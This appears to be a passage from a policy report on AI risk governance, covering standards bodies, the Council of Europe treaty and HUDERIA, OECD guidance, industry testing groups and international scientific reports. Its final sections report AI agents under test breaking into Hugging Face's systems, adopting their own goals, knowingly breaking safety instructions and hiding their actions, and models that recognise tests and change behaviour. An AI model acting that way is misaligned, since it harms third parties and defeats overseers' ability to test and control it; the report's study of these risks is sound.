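Standards bodies defend their slow process as necessary for broad agreement. ISO puts its standards to a vote of national organisations from many countries, including China, which is outside both the Network and the OECD's reporting scheme. A company in Shenzhen or a regulator in Nairobi may accept an ISO text more readily than guidance from ten governments or an accord signed at the White House. National guidance is also easier to change for political reasons. For example, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework.

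This argument is weaker if the people affected by a standard have little say in it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission responded by citing a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia.

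Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the committee does not publish its members' employers or clients. Even the Commission's officials can see only which national organisation appointed an expert. The survey also counts people without measuring their influence, and an engineer whose company pays for several days of standards work a month can do more than a volunteer who attends an occasional meeting. An "independent" consultant may have clients in the industry.

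Consumer, environmental and trade union groups have guaranteed access, and the EU pays for part of their work. They can comment on drafts and publish an opinion that national members see before they vote, but the opinion does not count in the ballot, according to slides for a CEN-CENELEC training event (2026). Cost can also be an obstacle for smaller groups. DIN, for example, sells the German draft of the risk management standard for at least €173.40.

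The legal status of these texts makes the secrecy harder to defend. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover minutes and drafts, because a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had left this question open.

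The case ended in November 2026 with no finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman still asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the experts' affiliations and the minutes would be a good start. It would take little time, and critics could then check the claim that industry dominates.

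A three-year standards process is acceptable for how a company assigns responsibility or keeps records, because those practices change slowly. Methods for testing AI agents can become outdated within a year, so a detailed standard might require developers to run tests that their newest models had already made useless. It makes more sense for a standard to require valid and reproducible tests and for institutes to update the methods in guidance, which is how the EU's code and the Network's document now work together. However, guidance gives companies less legal certainty, and it gives an institute's few members more power over what counts as good practice.

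Neither process settles how much risk is acceptable. The draft European standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the level, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. Regulators and courts can draw on decades of discrimination law to decide whether a company's criteria for hiring software are too lax, but they have no comparable body of law for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

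## Assessing effects on human rights with Council of Europe, UNESCO and OECD methods

Technical standards mostly cover how a company organises its work. Other methods start with the people an AI system might harm, such as a family waiting for a benefit payment that software has delayed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty that requires governments to manage such risks and a voluntary method for assessing them.

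### The duty in the Framework Convention

Article 16 of the Council's Framework Convention on AI requires each state that joins to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the full text. The measures must:

- reflect how people will use a system, and how severe and probable the harm could be;
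- take in the views of people whose rights are at stake, where appropriate;
- continue throughout the system's life, with monitoring and written records;
- require testing before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate.

States must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI they judge incompatible with human rights. People whose rights an AI system could significantly affect should have somewhere to complain and be able to get enough information to contest a decision.

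These duties fall on states, so a company has to act only if national law requires it to. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding on benefits, do not start until December 2027.

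The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives states a lot of freedom over method. They can, for example, use regulation to sort systems into risk categories, or have the organisations that run the systems assess them. Testing may include giving independent auditors access. This flexibility makes the treaty easier to join, but two states could comply while asking very different things of the same company.

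The treaty excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights, so it does not cover much of the national institutes' work on unreleased models. The exception for harmful testing might have applied to AISI's incident in July 2026, when agents under test acted against real people, although Britain could have argued that the work concerned national security.

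### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

The treaty was not in force in late October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

The treaty will enter into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably come from the 15 other Council members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

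Five of the Network's ten members have signed: Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Signing shows support but does not oblige a government to carry out Article 16. Canada, Israel and Moldova reported at an April 2026 meeting that they were trying to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

### HUDERIA applied to a benefits office

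Governments and companies can already use HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the method into four elements: analysis of context, involvement of affected people, assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. Users can change the order or adopt only some of the elements. States that join the treaty can use HUDERIA or another method.

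In an invented example, a city receives 40,000 claims for housing benefit a year, and 800 of them contain fraud or serious errors. The city wants to buy software that ranks claims by risk so that staff can check the top 2,000 before paying. Each check delays payment by six weeks.

**Context.** The city's team describes the software's purpose, its data and the people it could affect. It then looks for risk factors in three places:

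- The application: people depend on this money for their rent.
- The design: the software learned from past investigations, which may have concentrated on certain groups.
- The deployment: busy staff may trust the ranking too much.

HUDERIA supplies questions for each of these and a list of 17 areas of concern, including privacy, equality and social security. The team also has to ask whether AI is a sensible solution. In a trial on a past year's claims, the software flagged 2,000 claims and found 500 of the 800 bad ones, whereas checking 2,000 at random would find about 40. This gives the city a good reason to want the software, but the other 1,500 people flagged were honest.

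If this first analysis shows little risk, the team can stop. Here the possible harm is serious enough to continue.

**Involvement.** The team identifies who could be affected, particularly people with little influence over the system. It considers what its members might overlook, since officials with regular salaries may underestimate how much a six-week delay can harm a tenant. It then decides what to learn from people and how to reach them, including those without internet access. In the example, a tenants' group explains that some landlords start eviction after one missed payment.

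During the assessment, the team rates each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility (how fully those people can return to their earlier situation) and probability.

| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants wait six weeks for money | Serious for people without savings | About 1,500 people a year | Late payment helps, but debts may remain | Almost certain |
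| A delay leads to eviction | Very serious | Perhaps 20 households a year | Very hard to reverse | Likely |
| The software wrongly flags recent immigrants more often | Serious, as possible discrimination | About 450 people a year | Partial, since the flags may influence later checks | High, based on the trial |

The last row shows why the team needs separate results for each group. Recent immigrants make 10% of the claims but account for 450 of the 1,500 honest people flagged. If bad claims are equally common in both groups, the software wrongly flags 11.5% of honest recent immigrants and 3% of other honest claimants.

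HUDERIA has no formula for combining the four ratings. A city that multiplied them could give the eviction of 20 families the same score as a short delay for thousands of people. HUDERIA therefore advises users to consider both grave harm to a few people and milder harm to many.

**Mitigation.** HUDERIA ranks the possible responses from most to least preferred:

1. Avoid: the city pays claimants while it checks their claims. That would prevent the delays and evictions, but the city would have to recover money from some of the 500 bad claims.
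2. Mitigate: it removes data that reveals immigration history and compares error rates between groups every month.
3. Restore: it pays wrongly delayed claimants at once and helps them keep their homes.
4. Compensate: it covers debts and fees that the delay caused.

The plan also records who is responsible for each measure and how claimants can seek a remedy. The team repeats the assessment when circumstances change, for example if the city wants to use the software for disability benefits.

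The method would push a conscientious city towards paying first and checking later, which a test of the software's accuracy would not have suggested. But the city assesses itself, and HUDERIA has no pass mark. Officials determined to buy the software could rate eviction as "unlikely" and, because involving affected people is optional, leave out the tenants' group. The treaty would help somewhat, since it requires states to set up independent oversight of compliance.

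### How far HUDERIA has spread

HUDERIA is still incomplete. In April 2026 the Council of Europe's committee was working on detailed guidance for involving affected people, assigning responsibilities and buying AI systems. Practitioners had discussed an online version in February, according to the Council's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026).

There is more evidence of interest than of results. A Council of Europe agenda mentions a pilot among Ukrainian startups. The April meeting report records that South Korea and Egypt want to align their national approaches with models such as HUDERIA, and that several civil society groups use it or draw on it. The report gives no example of a system that anyone changed or abandoned because of an assessment.

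### UNESCO's two assessments

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has two methods based on its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country's ability to govern AI. It covers law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure, and produces a national report with recommendations. In the benefits example, such a report might show that claimants have no legal right to an explanation, but it would not cover the city's software.

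Dozens of countries have begun a readiness assessment. Totals that combine finished and unfinished assessments overstate how many countries have a completed report to act on.

Chile was the first country to complete a UNESCO assessment. In May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. The assessment was probably one influence among several, since Chile already had an AI policy and the bill's risk categories resemble those of the EU's AI Act.

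UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment is closer to HUDERIA because it assesses a particular system. UNESCO designed it mainly for public bodies that buy AI. These bodies first describe the system and ask whether AI suits the task, then work through UNESCO's principles, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. They can do this before signing a contract, when they can still demand changes or choose another supplier.

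### What the OECD asks of companies along the supply chain

The OECD's Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI is voluntary and meant for companies. It applies the OECD's existing guidelines for multinational enterprises to AI. Two OECD committees approved the text on 26 January 2026 (OECD, 2026). According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD published it on 19 February, during the summit in India.

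The OECD sets out six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into company policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Tell people what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate.

The main difference from HUDERIA is that the OECD guidance requires a company to look further beyond its own product. The guidance covers the whole chain from mining critical minerals and collecting data to effects on final users, according to the G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD*. The firm selling the benefits software would thus look at how its data supplier treats workers as well as how the city treats claimants.

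Under the OECD's general guidelines, a company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help to put it right. If the company is only linked to the harm through a business partner, it should use its influence over that partner. A small software firm may have little influence over a large data supplier or chipmaker.

Each step in the OECD guidance points to related provisions in other frameworks, so a company can reuse work it has already done. The OECD considers its guidance more thorough than existing frameworks on consulting affected people and providing remedies.

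In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), Australia's national contact point (AusNCP), a government office that promotes the OECD guidelines, calls the OECD's guidance the most comprehensive available on AI risk management. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, also finds it useful, but objects in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that it fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. Both views can be right, because a due diligence process can cover every stage of the supply chain and still leave companies to identify the risks at each stage themselves.

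Although the guidance is voluntary, people can complain to a national contact point about a company that ignores the underlying guidelines. The contact point can offer mediation and publish a statement, but it cannot fine the company or order it to pay compensation.

### Effects on people and abilities of models

Institutes' tests mostly measure what a model can do, while these assessments examine what a particular use of AI does to people.

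| Method | What it examines | Who normally carries it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | A system in its setting | The public body or company responsible for it | Rated harms and a mitigation plan |
| UNESCO readiness assessment | A country's laws and institutions | The government, with UNESCO | A national report |
| UNESCO ethical impact assessment | A system, often before purchase | A public body | Answers on possible harm and safeguards |
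| OECD due diligence | A company's operations and business partners | The company | Continuing measures and public reporting |
| Institute's model test | A model's abilities or safeguards | A national institute | Scores and findings |

The benefits software could do a great deal of harm without any of the abilities that worry the institutes, such as attacking a network. It classifies 95.5% of claims correctly, but software that flagged nobody would be right 98% of the time, because 98% of claims are sound. Neither figure measures who waits for their money or what happens to them, which is why HUDERIA warns against relying on accuracy alone.

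Impact assessments are less suited to frontier models. HUDERIA starts with a system's intended purpose and setting, but a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, and its developer cannot consult everyone those uses affect. Someone planning a cyberattack with the model will not complete an assessment, so directly testing what the model can do is far more useful for that risk.

Severity ratings are also harder for others to check than hacking test results. Another laboratory can repeat a hacking test and compare the scores, but two careful teams could reasonably disagree about whether a delayed payment is a "serious" harm, and more data would not settle it. That is a reason to publish the reasoning behind the ratings rather than leave such harms out.

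Organisations that deploy AI need both. In the joint tests, agents carried out some frauds in Telugu that they refused in English. If the city added an AI agent to help people with their claims, that finding would be relevant to how it rated the risk for Telugu speakers. The city would still have to find out how many Telugu speakers use the service and what they could lose. ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on impact assessment, could help it record the answers.

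### Few links with the national institutes

Few links are known between the institutes and these methods. The clearest is in the EU, where the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. Under the Act, the AI Office, which also supervises developers' tests of the most capable models, must write a questionnaire to help public bodies make these assessments.

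HUDERIA began as a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which is separate from AISI. The report of the Council's April 2026 meeting mentions no AI safety institute, but it covers only that meeting.

The institutes' mandates explain much of this distance. AISI no longer covers bias and discrimination, and CAISI concentrates on national security. Their staff could still help with the technical parts of an assessment, such as checking whether a supplier's test results are reliable. Equality bodies, welfare lawyers and claimants' organisations are more likely to have the expertise to judge how a wrongly delayed payment affects a family.

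## Testing groups run by industry and mixed memberships

National institutes concentrate on a few frontier models and a few very serious risks, and rarely have time to test a bank's chatbot or a hospital's summarising tool. Groups outside government do some of this work, and one of them also lets rival developers exchange details of attacks that the developers would not publish. Much of these groups' funding comes from companies with a stake in the results.

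### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six are still its only members. According to the forum's *Our mission*, they fund it through fees and supply its board, and the forum does not lobby. Four of the six board members listed in the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) worked in policy, public affairs or global affairs. The founders had promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the forum's current account of its governance mentions only the director and the companies' board.

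Applicants to the Frontier Model Forum must show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and must commit to at least three years of financial support (Frontier Model Forum, *Membership*). xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members.

The forum had revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, less than a third of CAISI's budget. Its main public products are reports on how to carry out the safety frameworks that developers promised in Seoul. The reports mostly describe members' practices, and three deal with choices that matter a great deal for safety.

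The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a shortcut called a relative assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model the developer has already assessed, the developer may infer that the new one is no more dangerous. This saves time but stops working once a benchmark is saturated. Cybench, the hacking benchmark from the Network's joint tests, is close to that point. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task by spring 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

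A second report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), discusses what a developer should compare a new model's risk with, but leaves the question open. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it may hold a careful company back while competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline, which takes account of what is already available, allows "risk creep". Suppose each release raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% over the previous one, and every developer considers 10% acceptable. After ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was at the start, although nobody approved an increase of that size.

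The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outside testers a supporting role. They can confirm a developer's findings, check them with different methods or add expertise the developer lacks. The developer decides when outside testing is appropriate. The EU's code of practice is stricter, since its signatories commit to using independent evaluators unless an exception applies.

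The forum also helps pay for research. Its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with about $12 million. The forum took over the fund from the Meridian Institute after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. SecureBio, an outside group, led that work.

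### What the companies tell each other

In March 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information about flaws in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats (such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model), and dangerous capabilities. A company that discovers a way to extract weapons instructions from a model can warn the other members without publishing the method.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared collections of such tricks and used the exchange to build datasets for testing. It gives no totals and no example of a company fixing a flaw because of a warning, so outsiders cannot judge how much the exchange has achieved. Sharing with other developers and governments was still at the planning stage.

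The exchange also does not replace incident reporting to a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating the two as the same, because a single mechanism could be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland (2026). Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Meserole treats unauthorised distillation as a security threat because the copy gains abilities without the original's safeguards. This is a real concern, but the companies would have a commercial reason to stop the copying even if it were harmless.

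The forum's documented links with national institutes are mostly consultation. It was a founding member of the consortium that the American institute set up in February 2024. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists its responses to that institute's questions about biological and chemical models, its comments on NIST's outline of a testing standard, and its March 2026 response to CAISI's questions about agent security. CAISI's testing agreements are with individual developers rather than the forum.

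The forum's ideas may also reach auditors through formal standards. Meserole testified that the forum contributes to standards work, and cited a project at INCITS, an American standards committee, to write a standard for managing the risks particular to frontier AI. A practice that companies first described in their own reports could then become a requirement for others.

### AILuminate: 24,000 prompts and five grades

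MLCommons is a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, and companies pay to join. It was known for measuring the speed of AI hardware before it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, in December 2024. Its founder, Peter Mattson, told AIwire that the aim was "near-term, practical" product safety (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024).

Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, set out 12 categories of hazard:

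- Physical: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm.
- Non-physical: non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, defamation, hate and invasion of privacy.
- Dependent on context: sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice.

An earlier trial version had tests for only seven categories, and *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* warned readers not to use that version to assess safety.

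Version 1.0 of AILuminate has 24,000 prompts per language. Half are public for developers to practise on. MLCommons keeps the other half private for the official test so that developers cannot train their models on them. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* reports that none of the models in the first round had seen the test prompts in advance.

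In the official test, a group of AI models trained to recognise unsafe answers decides which responses break the rules. Testers can run the benchmark on a model alone or on a product with filters around it, according to OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, so a buyer should check which one was graded.

MLCommons sets every grade except the top one by comparison with two openly available models, chosen from the safest with no more than 15 billion parameters. The last column assumes, for illustration, that these reference models give unacceptable answers to 2% of prompts.

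| Grade | Rate of unacceptable answers | Number in 12,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Fewer than 120 |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 720 |

A rating of "Good" means that a system is about as safe as the best small open models were when MLCommons set the scale. A company with millions of users might need a much safer system.

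Comparing models with a reference partly protects their grades from mistakes by the automated judges. If the judges miss half of the harmful answers from every model, the ratios between models stay the same. False alarms do more damage, because even a perfect model could not earn "Excellent" if the judges wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as harmful. Its measured rate would be 1% instead of zero. If the judges are more lenient with one model's style than another's, the ranking may also be wrong.

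Version 1.0 tests single exchanges, not long conversations or agents. It also measures how a model responds to harmful requests, not what it could do without its safeguards. A model could earn "Excellent" and still be very capable at hacking once someone removed those safeguards. MLCommons has since added a separate, English-only test of resistance to jailbreaks.

The OECD's catalogue lists AILuminate, so a company can refer to it in a Hiroshima report. MLCommons worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on the Chinese version of AILuminate. MLCommons also belonged to the American institute's consortium but has no known agreement to test models with a national institute.

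### Singapore's assurance pilot

The AI Verify Foundation belongs to Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and its members include companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft. It is therefore closer to the state than the Frontier Model Forum is, although companies help shape its work.

In early 2025 the foundation and the agency ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations had already built or deployed their applications, so the firms tested complete products instead of models alone. The foundation's 2025 report on the pilot describes four difficulties.

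Participants first had to decide what to test. For a hospital tool that summarises patients' records, the worst failure might be leaving out an allergy. Doctors know this, but a testing firm may not, so the two had to work out the important risks together before writing any tests.

Suitable test data was also scarce. Companies seldom had a ready set of realistic cases, and their past records contained few of the rare or hostile requests most likely to cause a failure. People and AI models had to create these cases, which takes time and can introduce assumptions about what users do.

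Checking only the final answer made failures hard to explain. If a chatbot quotes the wrong refund policy, it may have retrieved the wrong document or misread the right one. Testers needed to look at the steps in between, which required the company's cooperation.

The last difficulty was grading the answers. People were too slow and expensive to grade all of them, but AI judges needed careful instructions and regular comparison with human judgements. The Network's members had the same trouble in their joint tests.

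The pilot is good evidence about the practical obstacles to testing but weak evidence about how safe such products are. The companies volunteered, and each pair chose its own tests, so the results cannot give an overall failure rate.

Singapore's work has the clearest practical link with the national institutes. The Network's 2026 guidance recommends the foundation's testing program, Moonshot, and the Singaporean institute's paper on testing whole systems discusses many of the problems that the pilot's participants had. An evaluator in Kenya or Canada who follows the guidance may therefore use software from a foundation whose members include developers. This is a limited concern, because the evaluator can inspect the code and choose different tests.

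### The ITU and a Chinese call to share tests

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards. Its members are governments, but companies and universities can pay to join its technical work. Its Study Group 21 works on benchmarks for AI. Tanner and colleagues report that a workshop on 8 July 2026, during the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, built on this work.

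At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy, launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, a call for organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. Tanner and colleagues name no other participants and no shared test or result, so the initiative is best understood for now as an invitation. They also mention no national institute in connection with the initiative or the workshop.

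The ITU could still become important because China and many countries outside the Network already belong to it. A government with no evaluators of its own might prefer a benchmark from a UN agency to one from ten mostly rich countries. But some participants in a July discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. Developers could then face two sets of tests for the same product.

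### When developers help to write their own tests

A developer that helps write a test has an interest in making it easy to pass. It could favour risks it already handles well, set a lenient threshold or recommend methods that smaller rivals can't afford. It could do so without bad faith, since its engineers may believe their own company's practice is the sensible one.

Mengesha (2026) also points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies bear the cost of precautions, while the benefits go mostly to others. Vague commitments also leave a company more room to negotiate with regulators and competitors. A voluntary group will therefore tend to agree on measures that are easy for its members, such as exchanging jailbreaks, before it agrees on anything that could stop a release.

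A plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI would worsen the conflict. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

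*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. FINRA is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but dropped the idea when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. Without that oversight, the companies would fund the body that sets the standards for certifying their auditors, and no federal agency would supervise it.

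The proposed organisation's relationship with CAISI is unsettled. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, some people in the working group want the organisation to supplement CAISI's tests because they doubt that CAISI has the resources to do enough. Others in the industry fear that the standards would keep out competitors, especially developers of open models. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such bodies solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation.

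Developers reply that only they have the knowledge and access to write good tests. They see how millions of people try to misuse their models, and they can run a model without its safeguards or inspect its training data. An outsider without this information may spend months testing for an attack that no longer works. The institutes' experience supports this point, since they depend on developers for early access and for versions without safeguards.

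The argument is much stronger for access than for knowledge. Virologists know better than software engineers which laboratory problems are hard, and AISI built its own simulated networks for hacking tests. Developers control access and can grant it to others, so *Frontier AI auditing* proposes that outside auditors get deep access to companies' non-public information.

Developers should therefore help with tests, but other people should choose the final questions, set the pass mark and decide what to publish. MLCommons' use of private prompts shows that at least choosing the questions this way is practical. Setting the pass mark is harder, because it requires judging how much risk the public should bear. Mengesha suggests giving comparable decisions to a rotating panel of independent experts, as part of a public registry of companies' and governments' plans for responding to a crisis. The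 panel would choose the crisis scenarios and the criteria for auditing the plans, which would make it harder for companies to write rules that suit themselves.

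## International scientific reports on AI risk

Two international reviews of the evidence on AI risk give governments a source of information besides developers, which have products to sell, and national institutes, which some countries lack. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is part of the United Nations. Both review what companies, universities and national institutes have published, and neither involves testing models. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both.

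### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit mandated the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The panel advises the writers, who decide what the report contains.

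Britain is more involved in the report than any other country. Its government commissioned the report, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* places the secretariat within AISI, which shares the work with Mila, the institute that Bengio founded. The 2026 edition carries a publication number from the British science ministry, AISI's parent department. AISI therefore helps organise a review of a field in which it is one of the main testers. The writers' control over the content is the main protection against this conflict of interest.

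The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes no specific policy recommendations. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the three questions the report answers: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what approaches exist for managing those risks. Governments that disagree about regulation can still accept a finding that a safeguard often fails, though they can do so without acting on it.

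### What the 2026 edition found about testing

The most important finding for national institutes is that tests before release have become less reliable. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release, according to the executive summary reproduced by the blog barnoldlaw (2026). Such abilities already exist in hacking, where AAP reports that an AI agent finished in the top 5% of entrants at a large contest in 2025.

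Because no single method is reliable, the report recommends layers of protection, including threat modelling (working out who might cause harm and how), tests for dangerous abilities, and incident reporting. If three independent safeguards each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand gets past all of them. But safeguards often share weaknesses, such as relying on tests that a model can recognise, so a single trick can defeat all three.

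The reports' advice on managing risk is close to a policy recommendation, but it describes what works without saying who should be required to do it.

The report appeared in early February 2026. At a session with AISI's director on 20 February, the report's chair, Bengio, singled out the risk from AI agents that work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). That summer, agents caused the incident that became the subject of the UN panel's first special study.

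### How the UN panel came about

A UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, and governments committed to one the same month in the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted the panel's terms of reference without a vote, in resolution 79/325.

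| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Experts | Over 100 contributors | 40 members |
| Governments' role | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members |
| Secretariat | AISI and Mila | UN digital office, with other UN bodies |
| Subject | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military |
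| Latest report | February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |

The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 from the Secretary-General's shortlist. They come from all five UN regions and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They elected Bengio and Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report shows signs of haste in places. For example, the summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, compared with 1940. The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

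### The panel on testing

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) begins its findings by arguing that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Several of its reasons, such as saturated benchmarks and models that recognise when they are being tested, also appear in the Network's guidance. The panel puts more weight on who holds the information. Developers design most safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine.

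It describes three responses, each with an obstacle:

- Tests in which an AI has to carry out a task in a working environment. These cost far more to build than a quiz, and few organisations have paid for them.
- Methods for looking inside a model, such as a program that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. On a closed model, outsiders would need white-box access to use one.
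- Monitoring after release, through incident reports and data on how people use AI. Developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and they cannot see what people do with models they have downloaded.

Like Singapore's institute, the panel wants evaluators to test the whole system that people use, and it cites the Princeton group's work on unreliable agents.

The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and finds that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Its analysis is persuasive and explains why testing is hard, but it gives an institute few instructions, so an evaluator would still need the Network's document to run a test.

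Some of the report's figures were out of date within months. The panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%, though with the help of tools. An annual report cannot keep up with this pace, so the panel also publishes shorter "thematic briefs".

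### The first brief and the argument over blame

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident on 21 September. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had warned that three conditions could lead to it: an unintended goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had come together in a real system.

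The panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

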